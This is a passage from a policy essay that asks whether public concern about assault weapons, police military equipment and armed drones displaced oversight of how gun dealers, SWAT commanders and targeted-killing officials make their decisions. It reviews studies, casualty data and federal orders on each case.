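Estimates of the federal ban's effect on mass shootings are unstable. UConn ARMS's *Renewing Assault Weapons Ban Could Have Prevented Mass Shootings* describes a 2024 study by Alex Lundberg and colleagues, which estimated that the ban prevented five public mass shootings in its ten years. Earlier work by the same group had put the number at 11. They also estimated that a ban lasting through 2022 would have prevented another 38, a figure that the gun control group Everytown repeats in *Assault weapons ban could have prevented public mass shootings*. The results also depend on how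 massacres are defined. Stanford Law School's *The Assault Weapon Ban Saved Lives* (2019) defends a finding that the ban reduced deaths in shootings with at least six dead, against a critic who thought the threshold should be four. Morral notes that handgun murders and rapes also fell while the ban was in force, though the ban probably did not cause those declines.

Limits on large magazines may work better than bans on assault weapons. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2021) found magazine bans promising for reducing the number of victims in mass public shootings, and permit requirements promising for reducing the number of shootings. It found no apparent causal link between assault weapon bans and how often such shootings happen. A former senior White House official told ProPublica that, among the 2013 proposals, limits on magazines could help somewhat, whereas the assault weapons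 ban "does nothing".

### How the weapon affects the number of deaths

The weapon still matters. In *Is Gun Control Likely to Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968), the criminologist Franklin Zimring compared gun and knife attacks in Chicago. About 12% of reported gun attacks were fatal, roughly five times the rate for knife attacks (about 2.4%). Zimring argued against attributing this difference simply to determined killers choosing guns. Most of the killings grew out of arguments, and most people who died by gunfire had only one wound, which suggests that many attackers did not set out to make certain of a death. If many attackers had the same uncertain intentions whichever weapon they used, the gun itself explains much of the difference. Criminologists call the weapon's effect on how often attacks kill, with the attacker's intent held roughly constant, the *instrumentality effect*.

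It is hard to hold intent constant when comparing guns with knives, so a comparison among guns is more convincing. In 2018, Braga and the economist Philip Cook compared 367 fatal and nonfatal shootings in Boston from 2010 to 2014 for which the gun's caliber (roughly the width of the bullet) was known. Compared with small calibers such as .22 and .25, the odds that the victim died were 2.25 times as high with medium calibers such as 9mm, and 4.54 times as high with large ones such as .45. The number and location of the wounds and the circumstances of the attack did not differ much by caliber, so shooters with bigger guns do not seem to have been more determined or better shots. Braga and Cook calculated that if every shooter had used a small-caliber gun and nothing else had changed, Boston would have had 39.5% fewer gun homicides.

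That is larger than the average effect of focused deterrence, though the two figures are not strictly comparable, because one comes from a thought experiment in which every powerful handgun disappears and the other from programs that cities actually ran. Still, the result contradicts anyone who cites the weakness of the assault weapons ban as evidence that the choice of gun makes no difference. Braga and Cook measured this difference in ordinary street shootings, where a 9mm handgun gets much less attention than an AR-15.

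Gun control groups make a similar argument about mass shootings. Everytown (2026) reports that mass shootings involving assault weapons or high-capacity magazines had 400% more victims, and that the ten with the most casualties since 2016 involved both. A faster rate of fire and fewer pauses to reload plausibly explain part of this. But someone planning a massacre may choose an assault weapon for that purpose, and nobody has an equivalent of the Boston data to show that the shooters were otherwise alike. A shooter can also kill many people without an assault weapon, as a student at Virginia Tech did in 2007 when he killed 32 people with two handguns.

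Politicians also have a legal reason to focus on rifles. In 2008 the Supreme Court struck down Washington, D.C.'s ban on handguns in the home, so legislators largely cannot ban the guns that kill the most people. But all four federal appeals courts that have considered assault weapon bans since the Supreme Court's last major gun rights ruling, in 2022, have upheld them, according to Everytown, although the Justice Department is now suing over Virginia's. Legislators may therefore know that handguns do more harm and still concentrate on rifles because a ban on them can survive in court.

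### Money for prevention, from 2012 to 2025

Programs like Ceasefire were about as short of money before Sandy Hook as after it. If the argument over rifles displaced them, their funding should have fallen after the shooting, or at least stayed lower than it would otherwise have been. In 2012, before the shooting, the Obama administration asked Congress for $74 million for five grants that supported such programs and got $30 million. In its budget for 2014 it asked for $79 million, and Congress spent $31 million. Money was already scarce in early 2012, when Indianapolis applied for $1.5 million and only four of roughly 60 applicants received anything.

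The officials Beckett interviewed did not blame the weapons ban. Bruce Reed, who was Biden's chief of staff, thought budget concerns had kept the programs out of the plan, because a request for spending would have lost whatever Republican votes the White House hoped for. This is not entirely persuasive, since the plan did request money for schools. It suggests instead that the street programs were competing with school security, which also needs funding, while a weapons ban needs almost none. Congress ended up creating a $75 million research program on school safety, more than twice what it spent on the five grants. If anything displaced the clergy's request, it was fear of school shootings, though that fear may simply not have helped the request.

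Officials put less effort into the ban than its prominence suggested. A former official said the White House "did the bare minimum" for it, and some allies saw it as a bargaining chip. The main legislative push was for universal background checks, which most researchers expected to do at least some good in cities. Both measures failed in the Senate in April 2013.

The gun control campaigns provide a better case for displacement. A former congressional staffer told ProPublica that some legislators liked the street programs but faced no mass pressure to fund them. The national gun control groups might have supplied that pressure. The president of the Brady Campaign called himself "very supportive" of Ceasefire but said it was "not our lane", and Everytown said it concentrated on improving laws. However, these groups focused on gun laws generally, and it is hard to know whether their donors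 would have given as much to a campaign about policing and social work.

In 2022, by contrast, outrage over two massacres committed with assault weapons helped produce a law that funded programs against ordinary street violence. In May, gunmen with AR-15-style rifles killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A month later Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, its first major gun law in almost three decades. The act did not ban assault weapons, but it tightened background checks for buyers under 21, made gun trafficking and buying a gun on someone else's behalf federal offenses, and widened the definition of who needs a dealer's license. It also provided $250 million over five years for community violence intervention, which includes street outreach and other work with people at high risk. McBride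 had asked for twice as much over the same period, but $50 million a year was still well above the $31 million of 2014. In this case, attention to the artifact and action on its users complemented each other.

In April 2025 the Justice Department under President Trump canceled more than 300 grants. Reuters later counted 69 awards for community violence intervention among them, worth $158 million. The department said in its notices that the awards no longer served its priorities, which it listed as supporting police operations, fighting violent crime, protecting children and helping victims of trafficking and sexual assault. None of the stated reasons concerned weapons. The case therefore fails the oversight test, because a change of government is an unrelated cause.

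It is too early to judge what the cuts did. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates that murders fell by 18.1% in 2025, the year of the cancellations, so supporters of the programs cannot cite a national rise in killings as proof that the cuts did harm. The fall does not show that the programs were useless, because murder had been falling since 2022 and many cities had other funding.

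### Gun dealers

Almost every gun used in crime in the United States begins as a legal product, and a licensed dealer usually makes the first retail sale. The dealer can refuse anyone who seems to be buying for somebody else. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) decides which dealers to inspect and which licenses to revoke. Dealers and the ATF therefore make deployment decisions about all guns, including the handguns that a rifle ban does not cover.

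In 2000 the ATF reported that 1.2% of dealers accounted for 57% of the crime guns it had traced to active dealers. Some of those dealers had more guns traced to them because they sold more, but inspectors still had an obvious place to start. They had little capacity to follow up. In April 2013, the month the Senate rejected the weapons ban, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the ATF had not inspected 58% of dealers within the previous five years.

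Scrutiny of a gun dealer can change which guns it sells and how many reach criminals. One shop in Milwaukee had sold more than half of the guns that the city's police recovered from criminals soon after their retail sale. In 1999, after bad publicity, it stopped selling small, cheap handguns, and Webster and colleagues found that the number of new guns reaching criminals in the city fell by 44%.

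Congress has made such scrutiny harder. A 1986 law generally limits the ATF to one routine inspection of a dealer a year. Since 2003, riders to spending bills, known as the Tiahrt amendments, have restricted the release of data tracing crime guns to the shops that sold them. A 2005 law protects manufacturers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. The 1986 limit predates the national argument over assault weapons, which intensified after a school shooting in Stockton in 1989. The gun lobby backed all three measures, and its influence explains the weak oversight of dealers better than distraction by that argument does.

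The Sandy Hook rifle did eventually bring scrutiny to the company that made it. Families of nine victims sued Remington, which owned the Bushmaster brand, over how it had marketed the gun. They used an exception in the 2005 law for companies that knowingly violate rules on sales or marketing. In 2022 Remington's insurers agreed to pay $73 million, and the families won the right to publish thousands of pages of internal company documents.

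## Military equipment and the decision to send a SWAT team

In August 2014, a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, a black 18-year-old. Thousands of people marched in protest, and for days television news showed police facing them with armored vehicles and snipers. Much of the public anger focused on the "1033 program", named after a section of a 1996 law, through which the Defense Department gives surplus equipment to police.

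Departments pay only for shipping. One local official called the program "Uncle Sam's Goodwill Store", according to Good Authority's *The Trump administration said that militarizing the police reduces crime* (2020), by the political scientist Kenneth Lowande and his student Ayse Eldes. About 90% of the items are ordinary goods such as blankets, office furniture and power tools. The rest, which the government calls "controlled", includes rifles and armored vehicles. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported in *War Comes Home* (2014) that the yearly value of transfers rose from $1 million in 1990, under a smaller predecessor program, to nearly $450 million in 2013. About 500 agencies had received trucks built to survive roadside bombs, including the Ohio State University police, who had one to provide "presence" at football games.

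A police department both holds military equipment and decides when to use it, so this case is a clearer test of displacement than street shootings are. Displacement here would mean that debate over armored vehicles drew scrutiny away from the commanders who decide when to send a SWAT team into someone's home.

### Federal orders from 2015 to 2025

Soon after Ferguson, senators called for a review of the program and held hearings, and President Obama ordered his own review. In January 2015 he signed an order that led to a list of banned items, including tracked armored vehicles, grenade launchers, bayonets and .50-caliber guns. The program had only ever supplied three of the banned types, according to *President Obama's Executive Order 13688* by the Defense Logistics Agency, which runs the program. By April 2016 the agency had taken back 126 tracked vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623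 bayonets. Police kept their mine-resistant trucks, which have wheels rather than tracks. The ACLU (2021) later calculated that the banned categories made up less than half a percent of the controlled equipment in circulation.

The rest of the 2015 reform, which required departments to take inventory every quarter and submit to audits, got less notice. Congress also wrote some of the new rules into law, so that a local civilian body has to approve controlled items and departments have to certify that they have protocols for using them.

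President Trump revoked Obama's order in August 2017. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Trump Was Right to Reverse Obama's Policy on Military Gear* defended this, noting that the program recycles equipment the government has already bought. Tracked vehicles and bayonets became available again, but the rules Congress had put into law remained in force, as did the Defense Department's own ban on grenade launchers, which the program had stopped supplying in 1999. The criminologist Michael White told Scientific American that the reversal was "a big deal symbolically", which seems about right because the 2015 list had covered little.

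In May 2022 President Biden restricted transfers again. The same order limited chokeholds and no-knock entries by federal officers and called for better data on the use of force. Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025, as Corruption Tracker's *U.S. Police Militarization in the Age of Trump ICE Raids* recounts. That April he went further than in 2017. In an order titled *Strengthening and Unleashing America's Law Enforcement to Pursue Criminals*, he told officials to increase the supply of surplus military equipment within 90 days. He also told the attorney general to review all federal consent decrees, court-enforced agreements to reform police departments, and to change or end any that "unduly impede" police work. The program is still running. In November 2026 The Maine Monitor's *Waterville acquires armored Peacekeeper* reported that a small city had used it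 to get a 1989 armored vehicle for its Critical Response Team.

Biden tightened the rules on both police equipment and police conduct, and Trump loosened both in 2025. If concern about equipment displaced oversight of conduct, one might instead expect politicians to tighten the equipment rules and neglect the conduct rules. The two kinds of rules probably moved together because of each president's general view of the police, more than because one affected the other.

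### Who sends a SWAT team, and why

Los Angeles created the first special weapons and tactics (SWAT) team in the late 1960s for emergencies such as riots, snipers and hostage-taking. Police departments usually decide when to send one. A judge has normally approved a team's search of a home, but the warrant rarely specifies whether police may use a battering ram, a stun grenade or twenty officers with rifles.

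In January 2011 a SWAT team in Framingham, Massachusetts, broke down Eurie Stamp's door while he was watching a baseball game in his pajamas. The team was looking for his girlfriend's son, who was suspected of selling drugs. Other officers had arrested the son outside minutes earlier, but the team went ahead with the raid. Stamp, who was 68, was lying face down on the floor as ordered when an officer's gun went off and killed him. The town later disbanded the team. Taking away the team's surplus equipment would not have corrected the decision to carry out the raid after the arrest.

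To find out how typical such raids are, the ACLU requested records from more than 260 agencies and analyzed 818 deployments by 20 of them, mostly from 2011 and 2012. Of these deployments, 79% were to carry out a search warrant and 62% were drug searches. Only 7% involved a hostage, a barricaded suspect or an active shooter. When officers expected to find a weapon, they found one 35% of the time. The ACLU campaigns against these raids and does not present its sample as nationally representative. Many of the police reports it received were partly blank.

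Better data came from Maryland, which for a few years required every police agency to report each SWAT deployment. Mummolo (2018), in *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime*, obtained the records of about 8,200 deployments over five years. Search warrants accounted for 91% and barricades for 5%, so most deployments were not emergencies. Officers forced their way in 68% of the time and made an arrest 64% of the time. They fired shots in 1.2% of deployments, and somebody died in 0.11%, or about nine.

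Maryland's SWAT teams were deployed more often in places with more black residents. In zip codes covered by three large agencies, a 10% higher black share of the population (for example, 22% instead of 20%) was associated with 10.9% more deployments per resident, after adjusting for crime, income, education and unemployment. That figure includes a later correction for a coding error. The same comparison between counties was not statistically significant, and neither comparison can establish that race caused the difference.

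Mummolo also tested whether SWAT teams make the public or police safer, using data on roughly 9,000 agencies nationwide from 2000, 2004 and 2008. About 29% of them gained or lost a team in that time, so he could compare the same agency with and without one. Violent crime rose by an average of 6.5% after an agency acquired a team, but the estimate fell to 4.3% and was no longer statistically significant when he allowed each agency its own trend. He found no sign that having a team reduced crime or protected officers. In Maryland, deploying teams more often also made little difference, although some versions of the analysis showed slightly fewer assaults on police. Departments choose whether to have a team, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

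### Research on the equipment

Most researchers studied the equipment rather than the raids, because the federal government had released data on equipment and few states recorded raids. Bove and Gavrilova, in *The Effect of Police Militarization on Crime*, found that transfers of military equipment reduced street crime. Departments might request rifles because crime was rising, so to separate cause from effect they used changes in US military spending, combined with differences in counties' odds of receiving equipment. Another group of economists found that tactical equipment reduced assaults on officers and complaints against them. Both studies came out in 2017, and Attorney General Jeff Sessions cited such findings when he announced the end of Obama's restrictions on transfers.

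The Monkey Cage's *Does military equipment lead police officers to be more violent* (2017) describes a study of counties in four states that found the opposite, linking larger transfers of military equipment to more killings by police.

All of these researchers relied on poor records. The data journalists obtained in 2014 gave county totals, although individual departments receive the equipment. If crime falls in a city while a suburb in the same county gets a load of rifles, researchers analyzing the county will attribute the drop to the rifles. The records also listed only what police held in 2014, but researchers treated them as a history of what police had received. Lowande found that about one in five weapons leaves a department's inventory within five years. The departments that gave up equipment also differed in crime and other outcomes, so the missing items could bias the results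 in either direction.

Gunderson, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment*, reproduced the earlier findings with the 2014 data but found no reduction in crime when they repeated the analysis with newer records for individual departments. Those records existed because Obama's order had required inventories and audits, according to Emory University's *Militarizing police does not reduce crime, new Emory data analysis finds* (2020). Concern about equipment had therefore made one part of policing easier to scrutinize, and the new analysis undercut the evidence Sessions had used. There is still no comparable national record of SWAT raids.

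### The recall as a natural experiment

Ideally, researchers would apply the substitution test by taking equipment from randomly chosen departments and seeing whether they carried on as before. Obama's recall came fairly close, because nearly all the affected departments complied and some others kept their equipment for arbitrary reasons probably unrelated to crime. *Police demilitarization and violent crime* (Lowande, 2020) used 3.8 million inventory records to compare changes in crime between departments that lost equipment and those that did not. It found no detectable effect on violent crime or officers' safety.

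This is good evidence against Sessions's claim that the restrictions endangered the public. It is much weaker evidence about substitution, because Lowande measured crime and harm to officers, not raids. Departments may have replaced what they lost, or the lost items may never have mattered. The recall was also small, and a SWAT team that returned its bayonets still had its rifles, its battering ram and probably its truck. The result does not conflict with the instrumentality effect, because that effect concerns weapons that wound people, and tracked vehicles seldom do.

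Interviews provide more direct evidence. The Policing Project's *Police Militarization*, for which researchers visited eight police agencies, concluded that ending the 1033 program would not stop militarization, because police can get similar equipment elsewhere, including through private police foundations and grants from the Homeland Security and Justice departments. It added that police often prefer these other sources because surplus equipment tends to be old. Police1's *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* (2026) reported that in July 2026 San Diego's council approved a robotic tactical vehicle donated by a private SWAT association. The same week, Palm Springs was considering a new armored BearCat to replace one about twenty years old.

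The 1122 program, which lets police buy equipment through the federal government, has gone almost unnoticed. The White House wrote in a 2014 review that "there is no compliance to monitor" because the program involves neither grants nor transfers. Women for Weapons Trade Transparency's *The 1122 Program* (2022) found no sustained academic or legal interest in it. The fame of the 1033 program may have made other sources of equipment easier to overlook, though nobody seems to have scrutinized the 1122 program before Ferguson either.

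SWAT raids do not depend on surplus from the Pentagon. A study of SWAT deployments from 1986 to 1998, which the ACLU cites, counted 34,271 for warrants, 7,384 for barricaded suspects and 1,180 for hostages. SWAT teams were already mainly serving warrants years before most of the equipment arrived. The ACLU wants to abolish the 1033 program, but concedes in *It's Past Time to End the Federal Militarization of Police* that police more often hurt people with guns, tasers, batons "and even bicycles" than with military equipment. Its 2021 analysis nonetheless connects the program to a protester whom police in Austin critically injured with a "less-lethal" weapon, because the department had five such launchers from the program at the time. The analysis does not show that an officer fired one of the five.

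### Rules on raids

Police serving a search warrant traditionally have to knock, say who they are and wait for an answer. They may skip this if they reasonably suspect that announcing themselves would be dangerous or would let someone destroy evidence, and they can ask a judge in advance for a "no-knock" warrant. Since drugs are easy to flush, the exception covers many drug searches. The Supreme Court weakened the rule further in 2006 by letting prosecutors use evidence that police found after breaking it. Legal oversight of raids was therefore poor well before Ferguson, so the equipment debate cannot have caused the problem.

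The fate of the ACLU's proposals is a better argument that concern about equipment displaced oversight of deployment. The ACLU published *War Comes Home* two months before Brown's death. The report's main finding was about how police used SWAT teams. It urged states and cities to reserve the teams for real emergencies, and it also asked for limits on federal equipment. After Ferguson, Obama adopted some of the equipment proposals, while Maryland's law on reporting SWAT deployments expired and the state had not reinstated it when Mummolo published in 2018. But legislators had set the expiry date before Ferguson. Obama also had a reason to start with equipment, because a president controls what the Pentagon gives away but has no direct authority over a local commander's decision to send a team.

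Mummolo's survey experiments suggest that pictures of military equipment make people think worse of the police who have it. He showed thousands of people the same news story about a police chief seeking a larger budget, with different photographs. In the larger survey, people who saw officers with rifles and an armored vehicle, rather than officers in ordinary uniform, were less supportive of police funding by about two points out of 100 and less keen on more patrols in their own neighborhoods by 3.2. Confidence in the department shown fell, but confidence in police generally did not fall significantly. People's comments suggest that some opposed more funding just because the department already looked rich, so the drop in support for funding is not quite a demand for oversight.

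Limits on no-knock raids followed a killing that involved little or no military equipment. In March 2020 plainclothes officers in Louisville, Kentucky, shot Breonna Taylor in her apartment during a drug investigation. A judge had approved a no-knock warrant, though the police said they had knocked. Louisville banned such warrants that June, Virginia did so later in the year, and Kentucky restricted them in 2021. Concern about military equipment was rising again at the same time because of how police had dressed and armed themselves at the protests over the murder of George Floyd. That concern did not prevent the new rules on raids, so this case does not show concern about equipment displacing oversight. The concern probably did not produce the rules either, since Taylor's death is enough to explain them.

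The equipment debate could do more for oversight of raids than it has. Friedman and Gillooly (2021), in *What Should Be Done about Militarization and the "1033 Program"*, found that most of the eight agencies had no policy on when officers could use the equipment they had received, even though federal law required them to certify that they had usage protocols. A department could ask for a vehicle for floods and then send it to a protest. Friedman and Gillooly propose that elected officials approve each controlled item, and only after the department has written down how it will use it. Each request would then give a council a chance to ask about raids, though the council might not use it. *Palm Springs City Council to Consider Acquiring Armored Vehicle* (2026) reports that the city put its BearCat on the consent agenda, whose items councils usually approve together without discussion.

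## Drones and targeted killing

In November 2002 a CIA drone fired a missile at a vehicle in Yemen carrying members of al-Qaeda. The United States was not at war in Yemen, but over the next decade it made such attacks routine there, in Somalia and above all in Waziristan, a part of Pakistan on the Afghan border. Natalie Allen, then a graduate student at the London School of Economics, cites estimates of 47 drone strikes in Pakistan under President George W. Bush and 321 in President Obama's first five years.

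Displacement is harder to judge for drones than for SWAT raids, because officials kept most of the drone program secret and having drones plausibly changed how often they chose to kill.

### Who chose the targets

The CIA and the military both flew armed drones, and each chose targets in its own way. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the *New York Times* in May 2012 that every week or so more than a hundred security officials met by video link to review suspects' biographies and recommend names to the president. The CIA ran a more closed process, mainly for Pakistan. Obama approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia and the riskiest third or so of those in Pakistan.

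In a *signature strike*, operators don't know who the targets are, but attack them because their behavior looks like that of militants. The targets might be a group of armed men at a suspected training camp. Officials have to decide what behavior is suspicious enough to justify killing someone.

An essay in *Commentary* defends the drone program against the charge of push-button killing by describing the shot as the last step in a chain of intelligence decisions. Analysts draw on informants, intercepted communications and long surveillance before anyone fires. The defense is fair, but it also means that a missile can land exactly where the crew aimed it and still kill the wrong man because someone made a mistake weeks earlier.

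The drone is a fairly ordinary weapon. It fires missiles that crewed aircraft can also carry, and less than 1% of the Pentagon's 8,000 or so drones carried weapons at any given time, according to the Stimson Center's *Recommendations and Report of the Task Force on US Drone Policy* (2014). Rosa Brooks and John Abizaid, a retired general who had commanded US forces in the Middle East, led the task force. Most of its other members had worked for the military, the CIA or the State Department.

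The task force identified a few features of drones that matter for targeted killing. A drone can watch a house for many hours, and several drones taking turns can watch it for weeks, whereas a pilot on board gets tired. A drone also has no crew to be killed or captured. And because drones are inconspicuous, a government like Pakistan's could tolerate the strikes without appearing to have welcomed American forces.

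### Whether the killing would have continued without drones

Charli Carpenter argues that opponents of targeted killing should oppose the policy rather than drones. Ending the policy, she reasons, would also end this use of drones, whereas a ban on armed drones would leave officials free to send commandos, crewed aircraft or cruise missiles. Allen likewise thought that protests at drone factories and bases distracted from targeted killing, and the political scientist Stephanie Carvin warned other scholars against "the magpie-like distraction of the 'shiny object' that is the drone".

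Chris Cole, who runs the British campaign group Drone Wars, quoted and rejected Carvin's warning in the group's 2015 piece *Think drone technology is not really the problem?*. He accepts that American targeted killing is older than the drone, but finds it "beyond belief" that the United States would have sent piloted aircraft into Pakistan's airspace for hundreds of strikes. He argues that a drone strike in Waziristan differs from a strike by a piloted aircraft because it would not have happened without drones.

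The Stimson Center task force reached a judgment similar to Cole's. Its view carries more weight because Cole campaigns against drones, while the task force's members were not hostile to them. They disagreed with critics who called the strikes illegal and rejected the idea that drones turn killing into a video game. But they doubted that the United States would have carried out nearly as many strikes in Pakistan and Yemen without drones. Crewed aircraft would have put too many civilians at risk, and raids would have endangered American troops as well.

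The task force cites an estimate that about 98% of the 465 targeted killings outside battlefields since November 2002 were drone strikes. The figure cannot show how many of these killings officials would have ordered without drones, but it is hard to believe they would have replaced more than 450 drone strikes with commando raids.

Both sides are partly right on the substitution test. Targeted killing would have survived a ban on drones, as Carpenter argues, but probably on a much smaller scale, as Cole argues. Each remaining attack might also have been deadlier. In December 2009, for example, an American cruise missile strike on a village in southern Yemen killed about 40 civilians, most of them women and children.

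Carpenter's practical advice still holds despite Cole's objection, because ending the policy would also stop the raids and cruise missile strikes. But the objection undermines the stronger claim that the drone was irrelevant. Cole also worried about other countries' use of drones. By his count, only three countries had used armed drones by 2015, and he expected many more to acquire them and find it easier to use force.

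Two of Walzer's examples illustrate his warning that drones tempt governments to relax their rules. In 2000, under Clinton, the CIA found Osama bin Laden's camp in Afghanistan. Surveillance photographs showed children's swings outside some of the huts, and the United States did not attack. Under Obama, according to Becker and Shane, officials counted every male of military age in a strike zone as a combatant. They could then approve a strike on a leader surrounded by unknown men without counting those men's deaths as civilian casualties.

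Walzer also suspects that governments add people to their lists of enemies simply because drones can reach them. He says American officials tried to make Afghan drug dealers legitimate targets, arguing that the Taliban profited from the trade, until NATO allies apparently blocked the idea.

Walzer doubts that a ban on drones would work, though he admits to finding the idea tempting. The ban on poison gas has held up fairly well, partly because gas can drift back over the army that releases it and terrifies soldiers on both sides. Drones pose little danger to the side using them. He therefore wants public rules for choosing targets and periodic review by officials independent of the president and the CIA. He blames Congress's lack of oversight on a lack of will, which is a different explanation from distraction.

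### Comparing civilian deaths

If drones killed more civilians than other aircraft, that would be a good reason to worry about the device, whoever gave the orders. Two well-known comparisons are weaker evidence of a higher civilian toll than they seem.

Larry Lewis, an adviser to the US military, used classified data to compare strikes by drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that the two caused about the same number of civilian casualties "per incident", but that drone strikes were "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause civilian casualties "per engagement". Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) reprints part of the study's unclassified summary.

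The published paragraph does not define an incident or an engagement. The two results would be consistent if an engagement is any attack and an incident is an attack that harmed civilians. For example, suppose crewed aircraft make 1,000 attacks and drones make 100, and 10 attacks by each harm civilians. If each of those harmful attacks kills two civilians, both kinds of aircraft kill two civilians per incident, but drones kill ten times as many per engagement.

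The *Guardian* reported that drones had caused ten times more civilian casualties than crewed fighters. Lewis's tenfold difference is per attack, but the *Guardian*'s wording is easy to misread as a comparison of totals. Drones released only about 5% or 6% of the weapons that aircraft used in Afghanistan in that period. If we treat each weapon as one attack and accept the tenfold difference, crewed aircraft would still have carried out more than 60% of the attacks that harmed civilians.

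Attacks are also hard to classify by aircraft, because crewed planes and helicopters often fired at targets that drones had found. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a Predator crew watched a convoy for hours before helicopters attacked it and killed as many as 23 civilians. This was a crewed strike if classified by the aircraft that fired, but military investigators criticized the drone crew, which they thought had "a propensity towards kinetic operations", meaning it was too inclined to attack.

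Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who then led a group that works to protect civilians in war, argued that drones had a poor record partly because operators and analysts had received too little training in how to avoid harming civilians. More training would have taken time away from missions, and commanders wanted more of them. Critics of the drone should therefore hesitate to blame the aircraft alone. This explanation passes at least part of the attribution test, since the same drones with better-trained crews would presumably have done less harm.

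The larger figure comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York research organization. In *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, Zenko and Wolf calculated that drone strikes were roughly thirty times more likely to kill a civilian than strikes by crewed aircraft. They used independent groups' estimates for the drone campaigns. Their figures for crewed aircraft cover strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, with civilian deaths estimated by the Pentagon, the monitoring group Airwars and the United Nations. They warned that no source was wholly reliable.

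Comparing drone strikes in Waziristan with crewed strikes in Iraq and Syria doesn't separate the effect of the aircraft from the effect of the campaign. Drone crews in Waziristan were usually trying to kill someone in a house or a car, while many strikes in Iraq and Syria hit fighting positions, equipment or buildings, often with no civilians nearby. The campaigns also had different rules, and different organizations counted the dead. The Iraq and Syria figures covered all coalition airstrikes, so some of the strikes counted as crewed were carried out by drones.

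The count of civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria was probably also too low. Reporters for the *New York Times Magazine* later visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq and found that one in five coalition strikes had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition had acknowledged. Zenko and Wolf had averaged the Pentagon's estimate with a higher one from Airwars, so their error would be smaller than the Pentagon's. But an undercount close to this scale could account for much of the thirtyfold difference.

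Official figures on drone deaths are no more reliable. In July 2016 the US government reported that 473 strikes outside conventional war zones under Obama had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians. Independent estimates for Pakistan alone ranged from 150 to 900 civilian deaths, though they also covered strikes under Bush. The gap may come partly from how each side classifies people it cannot identify. The blog Duck of Minerva (2014) praised a report by Lewis for following the laws of war, which treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Obama's officials had reportedly presumed that unidentified men of fighting age were combatants.

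The casualty data are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether drones deserve special concern. Cole and Walzer's argument about the number of strikes is better. A weapon that kills fewer bystanders per strike may still kill more in total if a government uses it far more often.

### What the attention produced

In March 2013, Senator Rand Paul spoke for nearly thirteen hours to delay John Brennan's confirmation as CIA director. Paul wanted to know whether the president could use a drone to kill an American on American soil. The legal answer would be the same for a rifle, but Paul probably would not have spoken for that long if the weapon in question had not been a drone.

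In May 2013, Obama announced new guidance for killing and capturing terrorism suspects outside war zones. Officials could approve a lethal strike only against someone who posed a "continuing, imminent threat", and only with "near certainty" that no civilians would be hurt. The guidance regulated deployment decisions and applied to commandos as well as drones, although the debate before it had mostly been about drones.

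*Double Standards* (2021) estimates that the near-certainty rule announced in 2013 reduced civilian deaths in Pakistan by about 12 a month, or two per strike, and prevented 320 casualties in all. The estimate relies on a sharp change when the rule took effect. But strikes had peaked in 2010, and the Stimson Center task force credited improved technology as well as tighter rules for a fall in civilian deaths. The estimate may therefore attribute to the rule an improvement that had already begun.

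In June 2014 a federal appeals court published a redacted Justice Department memo on the drone killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda leader, after the *New York Times* and the ACLU sued for it. In July 2016 Obama ordered agencies to take more care to prevent civilian casualties and to acknowledge those they caused. He also required the government to publish yearly death tolls for strikes outside war zones, and it released the official figures above the same day.

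These measures suggest that attention to drones and scrutiny of the people using them reinforced each other. Nobody can know what Obama would have done without the controversy, but he discussed the criticism at length when he announced the guidance, and officials had previously refused even to confirm most strikes. The case therefore does not show that concern about drones displaced oversight. Critics like Allen and Carvin do not identify any inquiry into targeted killing that the argument over drones blocked or weakened.

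The new oversight was weak, though. Walzer points out that the government never defined "near certainty". After a strike killed an American hostage, an unnamed official wondered whether the intelligence agencies meant the same thing by it as everyone else. A year after the guidance, the Stimson Center task force could find no serious official analysis of whether the strikes' benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

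The task force also criticized how Congress divided the work of oversight. The CIA reported its strikes to the intelligence committees, while the military reported its own to the armed services committees. Since the two usually planned strikes together, officials could put whichever one had the friendlier committees in charge. The law on covert action and secrecy caused this problem, and a calmer debate about drones would not have solved it. Later presidents could also undo the reforms Obama had made by executive order, and in 2019 President Trump canceled the requirement to publish yearly death tolls. Many grants for preventing street violence also ended later because of a change of government.

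The Stimson Center task force complains that debates about lethal strikes away from battlefields tend to "crowd out" a broader discussion of drone policy, including exports and civilian airspace. This is displacement in an unexpected direction, with controversy over one practice drawing attention away from the device itself.

That fits what happened in Afghanistan. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Who is dying in Afghanistan's 1,000-plus drone strikes* (2014) describes a "vacuum of information" about which strikes in the country were British and which were American. Britain had carried out more than 300 and said it knew of only one that had killed civilians, a 2011 strike in which four farmers died. Drones had attacked Afghanistan about as intensively as anywhere, but the secret killings in Pakistan caused far more controversy. If people had mainly feared the aircraft, Afghanistan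 should have worried them at least as much as Pakistan did.

The best evidence for displacement is the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which began in 2014. The American-led coalition relied mostly on crewed aircraft, carried out almost 35,000 strikes and eventually acknowledged killing more than 1,400 civilians. Airwars estimated at least 8,000. Even the coalition's figure is more than ten times the official civilian toll of Obama's 473 strikes outside war zones. Yet the near-certainty rule did not apply in Iraq or Syria, and the *New York Times Magazine* investigation did not appear until November 2017, more than three years into the campaign.

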